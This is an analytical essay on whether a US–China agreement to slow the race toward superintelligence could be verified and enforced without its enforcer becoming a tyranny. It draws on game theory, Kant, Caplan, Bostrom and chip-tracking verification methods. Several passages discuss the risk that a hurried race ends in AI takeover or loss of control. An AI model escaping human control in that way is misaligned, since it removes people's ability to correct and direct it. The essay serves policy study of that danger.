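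A state is never certain what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, A can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold rises with the payoff from racing while B holds back, which is 2 in the table. It is 1/6 if that payoff is 5 and 1/2 if it is 9. If the payoff is 10 or more, holding back is never better, however confident A is that B will hold back.

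In a trust dilemma, verification works by raising *p*. Inspectors only need to make each side confident enough that the other is holding back, which they can do without finding every violation. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that states probably wouldn't need to use force to uphold the agreement. They contrast this with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

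In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if cheating has consequences. Suppose B would start racing as soon as inspectors caught A, which would leave both states with 1. If the inspectors catch A in time with probability *d*, A can expect *d* + 12(1 − *d*), or 12 − 11*d*, from cheating. That is less than the 10 A gets from holding back if *d* is greater than 2/11, or about 18%. If racing alone were worth 100, however, the inspectors would have to catch A in time more than 90% of the time.

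How much power an agreement must create depends on which of the two games describes the race. In a trust dilemma, the agreement needs inspectors but hardly any punishment, so critics of a world authority have less to fear. In a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize, it needs either near-certain detection or penalties much worse than a renewed race, and somebody would have to be strong enough to impose those penalties.

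Even a government that recognises the dangers might choose to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the United States cared only about its own survival.

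The payoff table treats the two states as equals, but the United States is ahead and would stay ahead if both stopped today. China might therefore value mutual restraint at much less than 10. A Chinese government that expected to stay second permanently could prefer the risks of a race. An agreement might have to offer it something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits.

The table also treats each state as a single person. Katzke and Futerman count the end of American democracy as a cost to the United States, but a president or chief executive who expected to be in charge afterwards might count it as a gain. That leader could then face a prisoner's dilemma even though the country faced a trust dilemma. The leaders most tempted to seize power would have the least reason to accept restraint. But autocrats also have a motive for caution, because the official running a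 superintelligence project would be well placed to overthrow them.

Verification also raises practical problems. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for most technologies, because its development would require enormous data centres and would be distinguishable from most civilian AI. That distinction seems less clear now than it did in December 2024, because the same companies train frontier models, sell them to the public and use them to develop their successors. Inspectors might therefore not find a separate superintelligence project to inspect.

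Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can check now. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. In June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Such a promise can solve a trust dilemma if the others find it credible, but Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse.

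### Does racing put control in fewer hands?

A state that expects superintelligence to be decisive has a strong reason to hide its work, because a rival that stole a finished model would get most of the benefit for much less money. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that a superintelligence project might guard against theft by disconnecting its computers from outside networks and watching its staff closely. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places. These measures keep out spies, but they also leave fewer people who would notice if the project's leaders gave the AI an improper order.

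Speed has a similar effect. Legislators need time to understand a new technology, and engineers and lawyers need time to work out which orders an AI system should refuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project racing to build superintelligence would leave little time for this work and would develop the technology without public input.

Secrecy wouldn't necessarily make the state safer, either. Its rivals could keep up if their spies got through, and if the spies failed, a rival that expected to lose might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on the AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They think a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, couldn't see its progress, or believed they might still win.

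Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly finished. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. A war, or the fear of one, would also help anyone inside a country who wanted emergency powers, as the Forethought researchers argued in their work on coups.

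The evidence so far on whether competition is producing wartime secrecy is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

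This kind of secrecy comes from commercial competition, and a treaty between states wouldn't remove it. Ending a race also wouldn't make every project open, because the owner of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have good reason to guard it closely even without a foreign rival. An agreement could remove some of the pressure for haste and secrecy, but governments would still have to decide who inside each country may see and direct the most capable systems.

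### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only under two demanding conditions: it would have to bring a sudden leap in military strength and stop a nuclear power from retaliating credibly. If one country pulled ahead gradually, others would see the danger in time to interfere. They could also develop or steal similar technology, because gradual advances tend to spread across borders.

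The gaps between leading published models and their followers are small. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models by finding when a closed model first achieved the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

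Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate and put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. Performance on cyber tasks matters more to a power grab than general test scores, and Epoch AI put the gap on those tasks at six to seven months in October.

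These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Also, not everyone who can download a model can run it. The earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it to users lists 64 or more specialised chips. A rival government or a large company could manage this, but most citizens could not.

Automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into the enormous one that Forethought describes. If automation made progress ten times as fast, and a rival automated its research three months after the leader, the leader would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in those three months. The rival would then speed up too, and might stay only three months behind in time. But until it caught up, its AI would be as far behind the leader's as models from the middle of 2024 are behind those of December 2026.

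AI development has already accelerated somewhat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to AI itself, according to WSOC-TV. At that speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old rate.

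Among publicly released models, however, the leaders have not pulled away. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The gap has so far shrunk while research at the leading companies has sped up. This is evidence against a winner-take-all outcome at today's level of automation, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI did all the research and a company kept its best models to itself.

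Better AI would still have to produce a military advantage. To overcome a nuclear deterrent, it might have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even efforts designed by a superintelligence. They also report the argument that even brilliant ideas take time to go through procurement and production. These arguments don't rule out a decisive advantage, but a large lead in AI research would not be enough by itself.

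The conditions that would help people win decisively with AI also make it less likely that humans would remain in charge. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. A race to dominate the world could therefore end in a takeover by AI rather than by people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could reduce this danger without a treaty by sharing what they learn about AI safety, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

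### From winning the race to ruling at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a superintelligence that did what its controllers wanted would probably undermine the democracy that built it. Only a few people would direct it, perhaps in one company, in the project's leadership or in part of the national security establishment. An AI system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give these people a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup by them would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

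Superintelligence could give a country's leaders power at home as well as military superiority abroad, because it could do much of the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal can now stop a coup. By contrast, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, the president couldn't use them to replace Congress or collect taxes.

An AI system that put the law above its operators' orders might be a safeguard, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also have to remain accountable to democratic institutions. They suspect that such accountability may be impossible because superintelligence might create more power than any institution could effectively limit. In that case, they think the best remaining possibility would be an enlightened despot.

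This is the weakest part of their argument, because they don't show that several institutions could never share control. A court or legislature might have to approve certain uses, for example. The danger comes partly from how a country organises the project, and a badly organised one could threaten democracy even without a race. A race makes a bad arrangement more likely by encouraging haste and secrecy, though a well-organised project might withstand that pressure.

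Katzke and Futerman may understate the danger in another respect. They attribute the domestic threat to an advantage large enough to defeat rival states, but a domestic power grab would require much less. A president's opponents in Congress and the courts have no nuclear weapons, and they might have only publicly available AI models while the president had better ones. Even if the United States and China finished the race almost level and neither could conquer the other, each government could still have exclusive access to AI powerful enough to overpower opposition at home.

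Supporters of racing also fear a permanent dictatorship, but they expect it to come from a foreign rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States spend some of its extra time on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Their argument is a serious objection to democracies slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against an agreement that slows both sides, as long as each can tell whether the other is complying.

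Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate it into accepting American terms or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The plan also depends on American leaders choosing to use their lead to work on safety, when they might instead use it to get further ahead. A lead large enough to dictate terms to China could also make the people who held it very hard to remove from power in the United States.

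## Would an international authority itself become a tyranny?

Opponents of a binding agreement ask who would restrain an enforcer strong enough to punish the United States or China. This worry is much older than AI, and its most careful statements come from people writing about war and dictatorship in general.

### Kant's league of states

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), compared independent states to people living without a government. Each threatens its neighbours, and with no court above them, they settle disputes by fighting. People escape this condition by accepting common laws and a power that enforces them. Kant thought reason required states to do the same by forming a common state that would grow to include every nation. But states "reject in practice what is correct in theory", so he settled for a league that would keep the peace while letting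 its members govern themselves. He admitted that it would always be in danger of breaking down.

Apart from the reluctance of governments, Kant thought that separate states, even with the constant risk of war, were better than a single power that had absorbed the rest. He expected laws to weaken as a government spread over more territory, until it became a "soulless despotism" and finally collapsed into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from competition among free peoples rather than from a despot who drained everyone's energy.

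*Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) finds two reasons in Kant's wider work why a world state would be more prone to despotism than a large country. First, rulers with foreign rivals have to leave their subjects some freedom, because a country without it falls behind in industry and commerce, but the rulers of a world state would have no rivals. Second, their decisions would be so remote from daily life that few people would follow public affairs closely enough to resist abuses. Other scholars read Kant more narrowly. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads his warning as an attack on colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most states began in violence and could still reform themselves, so a violent origin can't be the whole problem.

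Kant feared what he called "universal monarchy", which didn't require a king. According to Franz Bosbach's history of the term, which Fang cites, it meant a supreme power in Europe with the right to intervene in every state's affairs by regulation and coercion. A body that could enter any country and shut down its data centres would have that kind of power, at least over AI. One that could only inspect and report would be more like Kant's league, and states could defy it just as easily. Kant also expected the league to spread outwards from one powerful republic, meaning a state that separates making laws from carrying them out. An AI agreement couldn't wait for that gradual spread, because it would need China from the beginning.

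### How rival states limit a tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the objection in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments, which try to control and remake nearly every part of life, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky.

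Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended mostly by luck. The Nazis lost power only because foreign armies defeated them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved. Their systems changed because later leaders, such as Nikita Khrushchev, Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the main reason for their change of mind was probably that freer countries existed. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system.

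A totalitarian government could keep its future leaders from doubting the system by shutting out foreign influence, as North Korea does. But it would then struggle to borrow new ideas, and after a few generations it might be so weak that other countries could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this trade-off. It could stagnate for centuries with no rival to overtake it and no happier country to make it look bad.

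*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists further protections that would disappear. Neighbours can now invade or intervene in a badly governed state, its people can emigrate, and technology developed elsewhere can reach it. The legal scholar Ilya Somin also argues, in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He expects voters to understand its decisions even less well than those of a national government.

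These protections have limits, some of which Caplan points out. Rival states help only if some of them are free. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian superstates divide the world between them, and none offers the others' subjects a better example. If an AI race ended with a few dictatorships, having several of them would do little for freedom. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand obedience without trying to remake human nature, have lasted well alongside freer neighbours. Many of them are reasonably prosperous, so their officials are only mildly demoralised when they travel abroad.

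AI could weaken the protections further. Caplan worried that brain scans and genetic tests would keep sceptics out of the leadership, and that life extension would keep one leader in office indefinitely. AI officials with fixed loyalties might have the same effect, since they would not lose faith after seeing how people live abroad. A dictatorship that relied on them might survive succession without controlling the whole world, though it would still have to keep up with its rivals.

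### How a treaty might grow into a government

An agreement about AI would be far from a world government, so Caplan's argument applies only if such an agreement could lead to one. He expects any world government to emerge gradually and peacefully. His main example is the EU, whose members he thought in 2008 had gone perhaps halfway to a regional government without any conquest.

Caplan describes how environmental policy might lead to a world government. In his scenario, governments decide that tackling environmental problems one treaty at a time is hopeless. They agree on a single treaty covering them all, put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, and set up a global agency to run it. Environmental rules affect so much of the economy that an agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running a great deal of domestic policy. Caplan doesn't think a world government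 would be inevitable, but he thinks it would become substantially more likely. An agency that controlled compute could expand in a similar way, because so many industries use compute.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on the blog Econlib (2008) and added that such a regime was probably more likely than most people think. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

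Much of the contrast between 0.1% and 25% is true by definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the number of countries stays the same. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence against steps towards a world authority than it appears. The 25% is more informative, because Caplan expected a world government to start as a democracy and gave it a one-in-four chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. Together with his overall figure of 5%, it implies that he saw at most a 20% chance of all countries merging into one. On these numbers, an AI treaty would add to the danger only by making a merger more likely. If it raised the chance of a merger by four percentage points, it would raise the chance of lasting tyranny by about one point.

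Caplan offers the figures as guesses, and there is little history to check them against. He points out that the Soviet bloc's collapse is effectively one observation, and there has never been a world government. As Democracy Without Borders argues, the claim that a world state must become a tyranny or collapse into civil war rests on factual assumptions about politics. Someone who values freedom as much as Caplan does could reasonably reject those assumptions.

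Caplan also assumes that countries will stay independent unless they agree to merge. In a footnote, he considers Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a country or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. He finds this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could reorder world politics. The small gaps between today's leading AI models support his view so far. But if automated research opened up a much larger gap, refusing to create an international authority would not guarantee that countries stayed independent, and might lead to a world government that nobody had voted for.

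### Might a world authority be necessary anyway?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody invented a technology that civilisation couldn't survive under its present institutions. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing while these conditions last, devastation will at some point become extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would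 be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

For example, a new weapon might give an overwhelming advantage to whoever attacked first. Every state might prefer that nobody used it, but still be afraid to wait. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of such a weapon. An authority that could reliably prevent every state from using it would solve the problem. In some other cases, where individuals could cause the destruction, states would also need intrusive surveillance of their own citizens.

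Bostrom accepts that such powers could be disastrous. A world government would be a "single point of failure", and if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress". It might also drift away from the public interest more easily than a national government, because it would be further removed from the people it governed. He therefore calls the need to stabilise civilisation only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger world governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he doesn't judge whether they do.

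The authority Bostrom describes could have a narrow mandate, because it would need to handle only problems where failure would devastate civilisation, such as wars between great powers and races to build the most dangerous technologies. He also suggests surveillance systems that need permission from several independent parties to operate and that show each official only the information they need. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

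But Bostrom's argument is a poor guide to who should hold the power. He acknowledges that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be enough. That would deal with the dangerous technology but leave the rest of the world at the superpower's mercy. Anyone who fears concentration of power needs a further argument for sharing control.

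Bostrom and Caplan also disagree about when to act. Bostrom wants the capacity in place early, because governments can take decades to negotiate an agreement and a new danger might leave them only days. He also thinks a well-designed system begun in a calm period could prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were truly doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated such threats and that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If so, even a real threat of extinction would not justify every form of enforcement.

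### Objections specific to AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, calls a worldwide AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that bans and pauses are largely futile because no major power will give up AI capabilities that its adversaries are pursuing, openly or in secret. He also warns that trying to remove one threat to humanity's survival can create another, such as war.

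Thierer's objection that a regulator wouldn't work is hard to reconcile with the fear of tyranny, because an authority that everybody can ignore doesn't threaten freedom. Both objections can be right if the authority can control weak countries but not strong ones. It would then take AI away from states that were never going to dominate anyone, while the most powerful states kept theirs. War also becomes more likely if governments respond to the authority's ineffectiveness by letting it use force against a nuclear power.

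Thierer thinks treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. Beyond that, he relies on constant communication between governments and developers, on professional norms, and on the United States keeping its capabilities equal to those of its adversaries. These measures would not create a dangerous enforcer, but they would do little to slow the AI race and would offer no protection if the people running the American effort to keep up seized power.

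Control over AI chips could give an enforcer unusual leverage. Uranium is used mainly to make electricity and bombs, so inspectors can watch mines, enrichment plants and reactors while leaving the users of electricity alone. AI chips do many kinds of work for many kinds of customer, so an office that decided who could have them would hold power over large parts of science and business. If democracies were already weakening when governments created that office, its leaders would face less resistance if they used it to stay in power permanently.

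The problem is worse if the agreement has to work against every state. The nuclear non-proliferation system did not prevent North Korea from building a bomb. An enforcer that could not tolerate even one such failure might need enough force to overpower any government that resisted, and very capable AI of its own to find hidden computing centres. It would then have a decisive advantage itself. But an agreement that licensed only the largest data centres and tolerated some smaller violations would give its enforcer much less power than one that covered every advanced chip.

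### Restraint without a single ruler

Rival states and a world ruler may not be the only options. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which nothing restrains states from attacking one another, and hierarchy, in which a single ruler restrains everyone else without being restrained. As weapons have become more destructive and reached further, people have had to escape anarchy over a larger and larger area, which Deudney thinks now includes the whole world. He concludes that a world government based on mutual restraint is necessary, and that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union.

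Deudney and Caplan both fear tyranny but recommend opposite policies. Caplan thinks independent states protect against it, whereas Deudney thinks leaving states unrestrained threatens freedom as well as peace. An AI race gives Deudney's view some support because it encourages secrecy and control by a few people.

Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and none rules the others. His example in *The Philadelphian system* (published online in 2009) is the United States between 1787 and 1861. Under its constitution, the states gave up some powers to a federal government and kept others, including their own militias, so they were neither fully independent countries nor provinces of a central ruler. The branches of the federal government also checked each other.

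The Union lasted for more than 70 years under such an arrangement, but then broke down in a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the federal government emerged much stronger. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and limits on federal power had helped to protect the people who owned them. Dividing power among governments doesn't necessarily protect people from their own government, and an AI treaty that left each ruler supreme at home would have the same defect.

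Rivals may also see a proposed union as a disguised attempt to dominate them. After the Second World War, Soviet leaders opposed Western plans for a world federation as attempts to impose American capitalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people around the world did not yet share enough of a common culture and society to support a world government, so such a government would have to rule by authoritarian means. Both problems would be smaller for a body with one task, because its members would not need to agree about much else.

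This is why the difference between a treaty and a government matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Richard Falk thinks a world government would need at least four features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some form of central leadership. An agreement that capped large training runs and sent inspectors to data centres would have none of these. Its members would keep their armies, courts and parliaments, and the inspectors could not make laws. Falk thinks the world can have humane governance without a world government.

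Caplan could reply that the agreement might not stay that way, since the EU began as a group of countries that wanted to trade coal and steel more freely. But the EU's growth is also somewhat reassuring, because its members had to approve each new treaty and Britain left in 2020 without a war. An agency will find it hard to oppress all states while it depends on them for money, staff and legal authority, though it would not depend on them in this way if it had its own army and the world's best AI.

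Some of the best protections against a tyrannical enforcer also help states that cheat. A right to leave lets a mistreated member escape, but it also lets a government withdraw and race to develop AI. Requiring several states to approve any penalty prevents one of them from taking over the agency, but it also lets a few of them shield an ally from punishment. Bostrom's idea of requiring several parties' permission has the same drawback.

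### How much risk of capture would be acceptable?

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answered a fellow speaker's warning about the severe risks of government by noting that anarchy has risks too. The simple calculation below shows how the two might compare, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any forecast.

Let *a* be the chance of a human power grab without an agreement, and *b* the chance that remains with one. Let *c* be the chance that a small group captures the body that enforces the agreement. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both under an agreement is (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). The chance that at least one happens is therefore 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), and the agreement reduces the total danger when

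1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) < *a*.

Rearranging this gives

*c* < (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose *a* is 20% and an agreement would halve it, so that *b* is 10%. The agreement is then worthwhile if *c* is below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. With a 5% chance of capture, the total danger would be 14.5%, which is below 20%. With a 15% chance of capture, it would be 23.5%, and the world would be safer without the agreement. A less effective agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is lower. If it reduced the danger only from 20% to 15%, *c* would have to be below about 6%.

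The earlier estimate of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future can't be used as *a*. It was not conditional on there being no treaty, so it may already include some futures in which an agreement reduced the danger.

So far the calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Caplan would object that a captured world authority might last much longer than a national dictatorship, which still has neighbours. Suppose capture would be *k* times as harmful as an ordinary power grab, where *k* is at least 1, and count only the capture if both happen. The expected harm under an agreement is *kc* + *b*(1 − *c*), and the agreement is worthwhile if *c* is below (*a* − *b*)/(*k* − *b*). If capture would be ten times as harmful, the highest acceptable chance of capture falls from 11% to about 1%. If a captured authority would last practically forever and the result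 of an ordinary power grab would not, almost no chance of capture would be acceptable.

An agreement might also collapse. If that returned the world to its earlier level of danger, *a*, the acceptable value of *c* would not change. The agreement would bring less benefit on average, but it would still be better than nothing in the same cases. The acceptable value would change if the danger after a collapse differed from *a*. States might rush to catch up with a rival that had been cheating, which would make a power grab more likely than if they had never signed. They might also have used the time to build better safeguards at home, which would make one less likely.

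The table gives the highest acceptable chance of capture under several assumptions, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 10% throughout. The rows about collapse are based on the assumption that nobody can capture the enforcing body once the agreement has collapsed.

| Illustrative assumption | Highest acceptable *c* |
|---|---|
| Capture is as harmful as an ordinary power grab, and the agreement lasts | 11.1% |
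| Capture is half as harmful | 22.2% |
| Capture is three times as harmful | 3.4% |
| Capture is ten times as harmful | 1.0% |
| 25% chance of collapse, followed by a 15% chance of a power grab | 13.0% |
| 25% chance of collapse, followed by a 30% chance of a power grab | 7.4% |
| 50% chance of collapse, followed by a 30% chance of a power grab | 0% |

In the last case, even an enforcer that nobody could capture would do no more good than harm. A fragile agreement can therefore be worse than none, assuming that its collapse would leave the world in more danger than before.

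The calculation leaves out war and AI takeover. An agreement that made those less likely could be worth having even if *c* were somewhat above the figures in the table. The risks of a national and an international power grab might also be linked, since a president who seized power at home could use that position to take over the international body.

People who disagree about treaties may mainly disagree about *k*, the harm from a captured authority relative to the harm from a power grab without an agreement. Anyone who captured an inspectorate with no weapons could hide violations and steal secrets, which would be serious but reversible, so *k* might be less than 1. Capturing a body with an army and exclusive access to superintelligence would give them much more power. Even then, *k* would be close to 1 if a power grab without an agreement would also give a few people permanent control of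 the world.

Giving the enforcer more power might reduce *b*, but it would probably raise *k*, and perhaps *c* too if more people tried to capture the enforcer. Suppose that arming the inspectors cut *b* from 10% to 5% but made capturing them three times as harmful as an ordinary power grab, instead of half as harmful. The highest acceptable chance of capture would fall from about 22% to about 5%, even though the agreement would be better at preventing power grabs.

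## How much surveillance would enforcement need?

How much inspectors would need to see depends on what the agreement forbids, how much hardware the forbidden work takes, and how hard governments try to cheat. An inspectorate that counted machines in a few large buildings would tempt a would-be dictator much less than one that could read everybody's conversations with AI.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. Their main example is an agreement that limits the size of training runs. To enforce it, inspectors would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre and then check what the chips were doing.

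### From the chip factory to the data centre

Chip making is the easiest stage to watch. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could visit them, install cameras and check their output against the owners' reports. People outside the industry would notice little of this.

Sales are harder to control. Each buyer would have to enter its chips and their location in a registry, and update the entry when it sold or moved them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites reports by six news outlets that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. Authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers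 worth $390 million.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But satellite images can't reliably distinguish AI data centres from others, and small sites attract less attention. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

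Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Training a new model uses the same basic arithmetic as running a finished one, and some AI chips do work unrelated to AI. Checking how companies use their chips is the most intrusive part of enforcement, because it could expose their code and models, which are their most valuable secrets.

### What each method would reveal

Scher and Thiergart find that greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could read all the code on a data centre's machines today, but few governments would let them. Methods that reveal less mostly need hardware that nobody has yet built or tested thoroughly. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

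| Method | What inspectors would learn | What would stay private | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspection | Who owns AI chips, how many and where | Code, data and models | Under 1 year; up to 2 for continuous monitoring |
| Remote location check | A chip's approximate location | Everything the chip does | 2–4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That a group can't efficiently join a large training run | Code, data and models | Under 1 year |
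| Power and network readings | Whether chips keep to work that inspectors have seen and approved | Code, after the first inspection | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | In principle, everything else | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Whatever its settings report | Depends on the settings | 2–5 years |
| Model tests inside protected hardware | Test results, and whether the tested model is the one in use | The model's parameters and the test questions | 1–4 years |
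| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know and will tell | Nothing for certain | Under 1 year |

An operator could satisfy inspectors without identifying every calculation by showing that the computing time left unaccounted for was too little for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 would equal 500 chips running all month. In practice, even an honest operator's records won't match the hardware's activity exactly, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

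Slowing the connections between groups of chips looks like the best option if governments need an agreement soon. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a few dozen or a few hundred can answer users' questions. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the limits might hinder legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make them ineffective.

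Verifying training by re-running parts of it requires more trust. The operator keeps a detailed record of each training run, including intermediate versions of the model, and a separate data centre repeats short segments to see whether the results match. That data centre only has to report yes or no, but it would hold secrets that Scher and Thiergart compare to the location of nuclear weapons, so both governments would have to be sure that those secrets could not leak.

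A secure processor, kept beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case, could record the chip's activity, restrict which other chips it connects to, or stop it from working without a current licence. If the security were good enough, inspectors might not need to know where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart want an international authority to be able to remotely change the rules these processors enforce as AI changes. Whoever controlled those updates might then be able to shut down a country's computing. A camera in a data centre is worse for commercial secrecy, but it can't switch anything off. The methods that reveal the least are therefore not necessarily the safest if a small group takes control of the inspectorate.

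Most of these methods need years of development, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, with serious effort and no speculative advances in technology.

A treaty might leave the choice of methods open. *Article VII* of one draft lets the treaty's technical staff choose and update them from a list that includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running. This would help inspectors keep up with new technology, but a government couldn't know when it signed how much access it would eventually have to give.

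### Could governments find nearly all the chips?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would use sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace existing chips, then move them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some text to the proposal but is not listed as an author.

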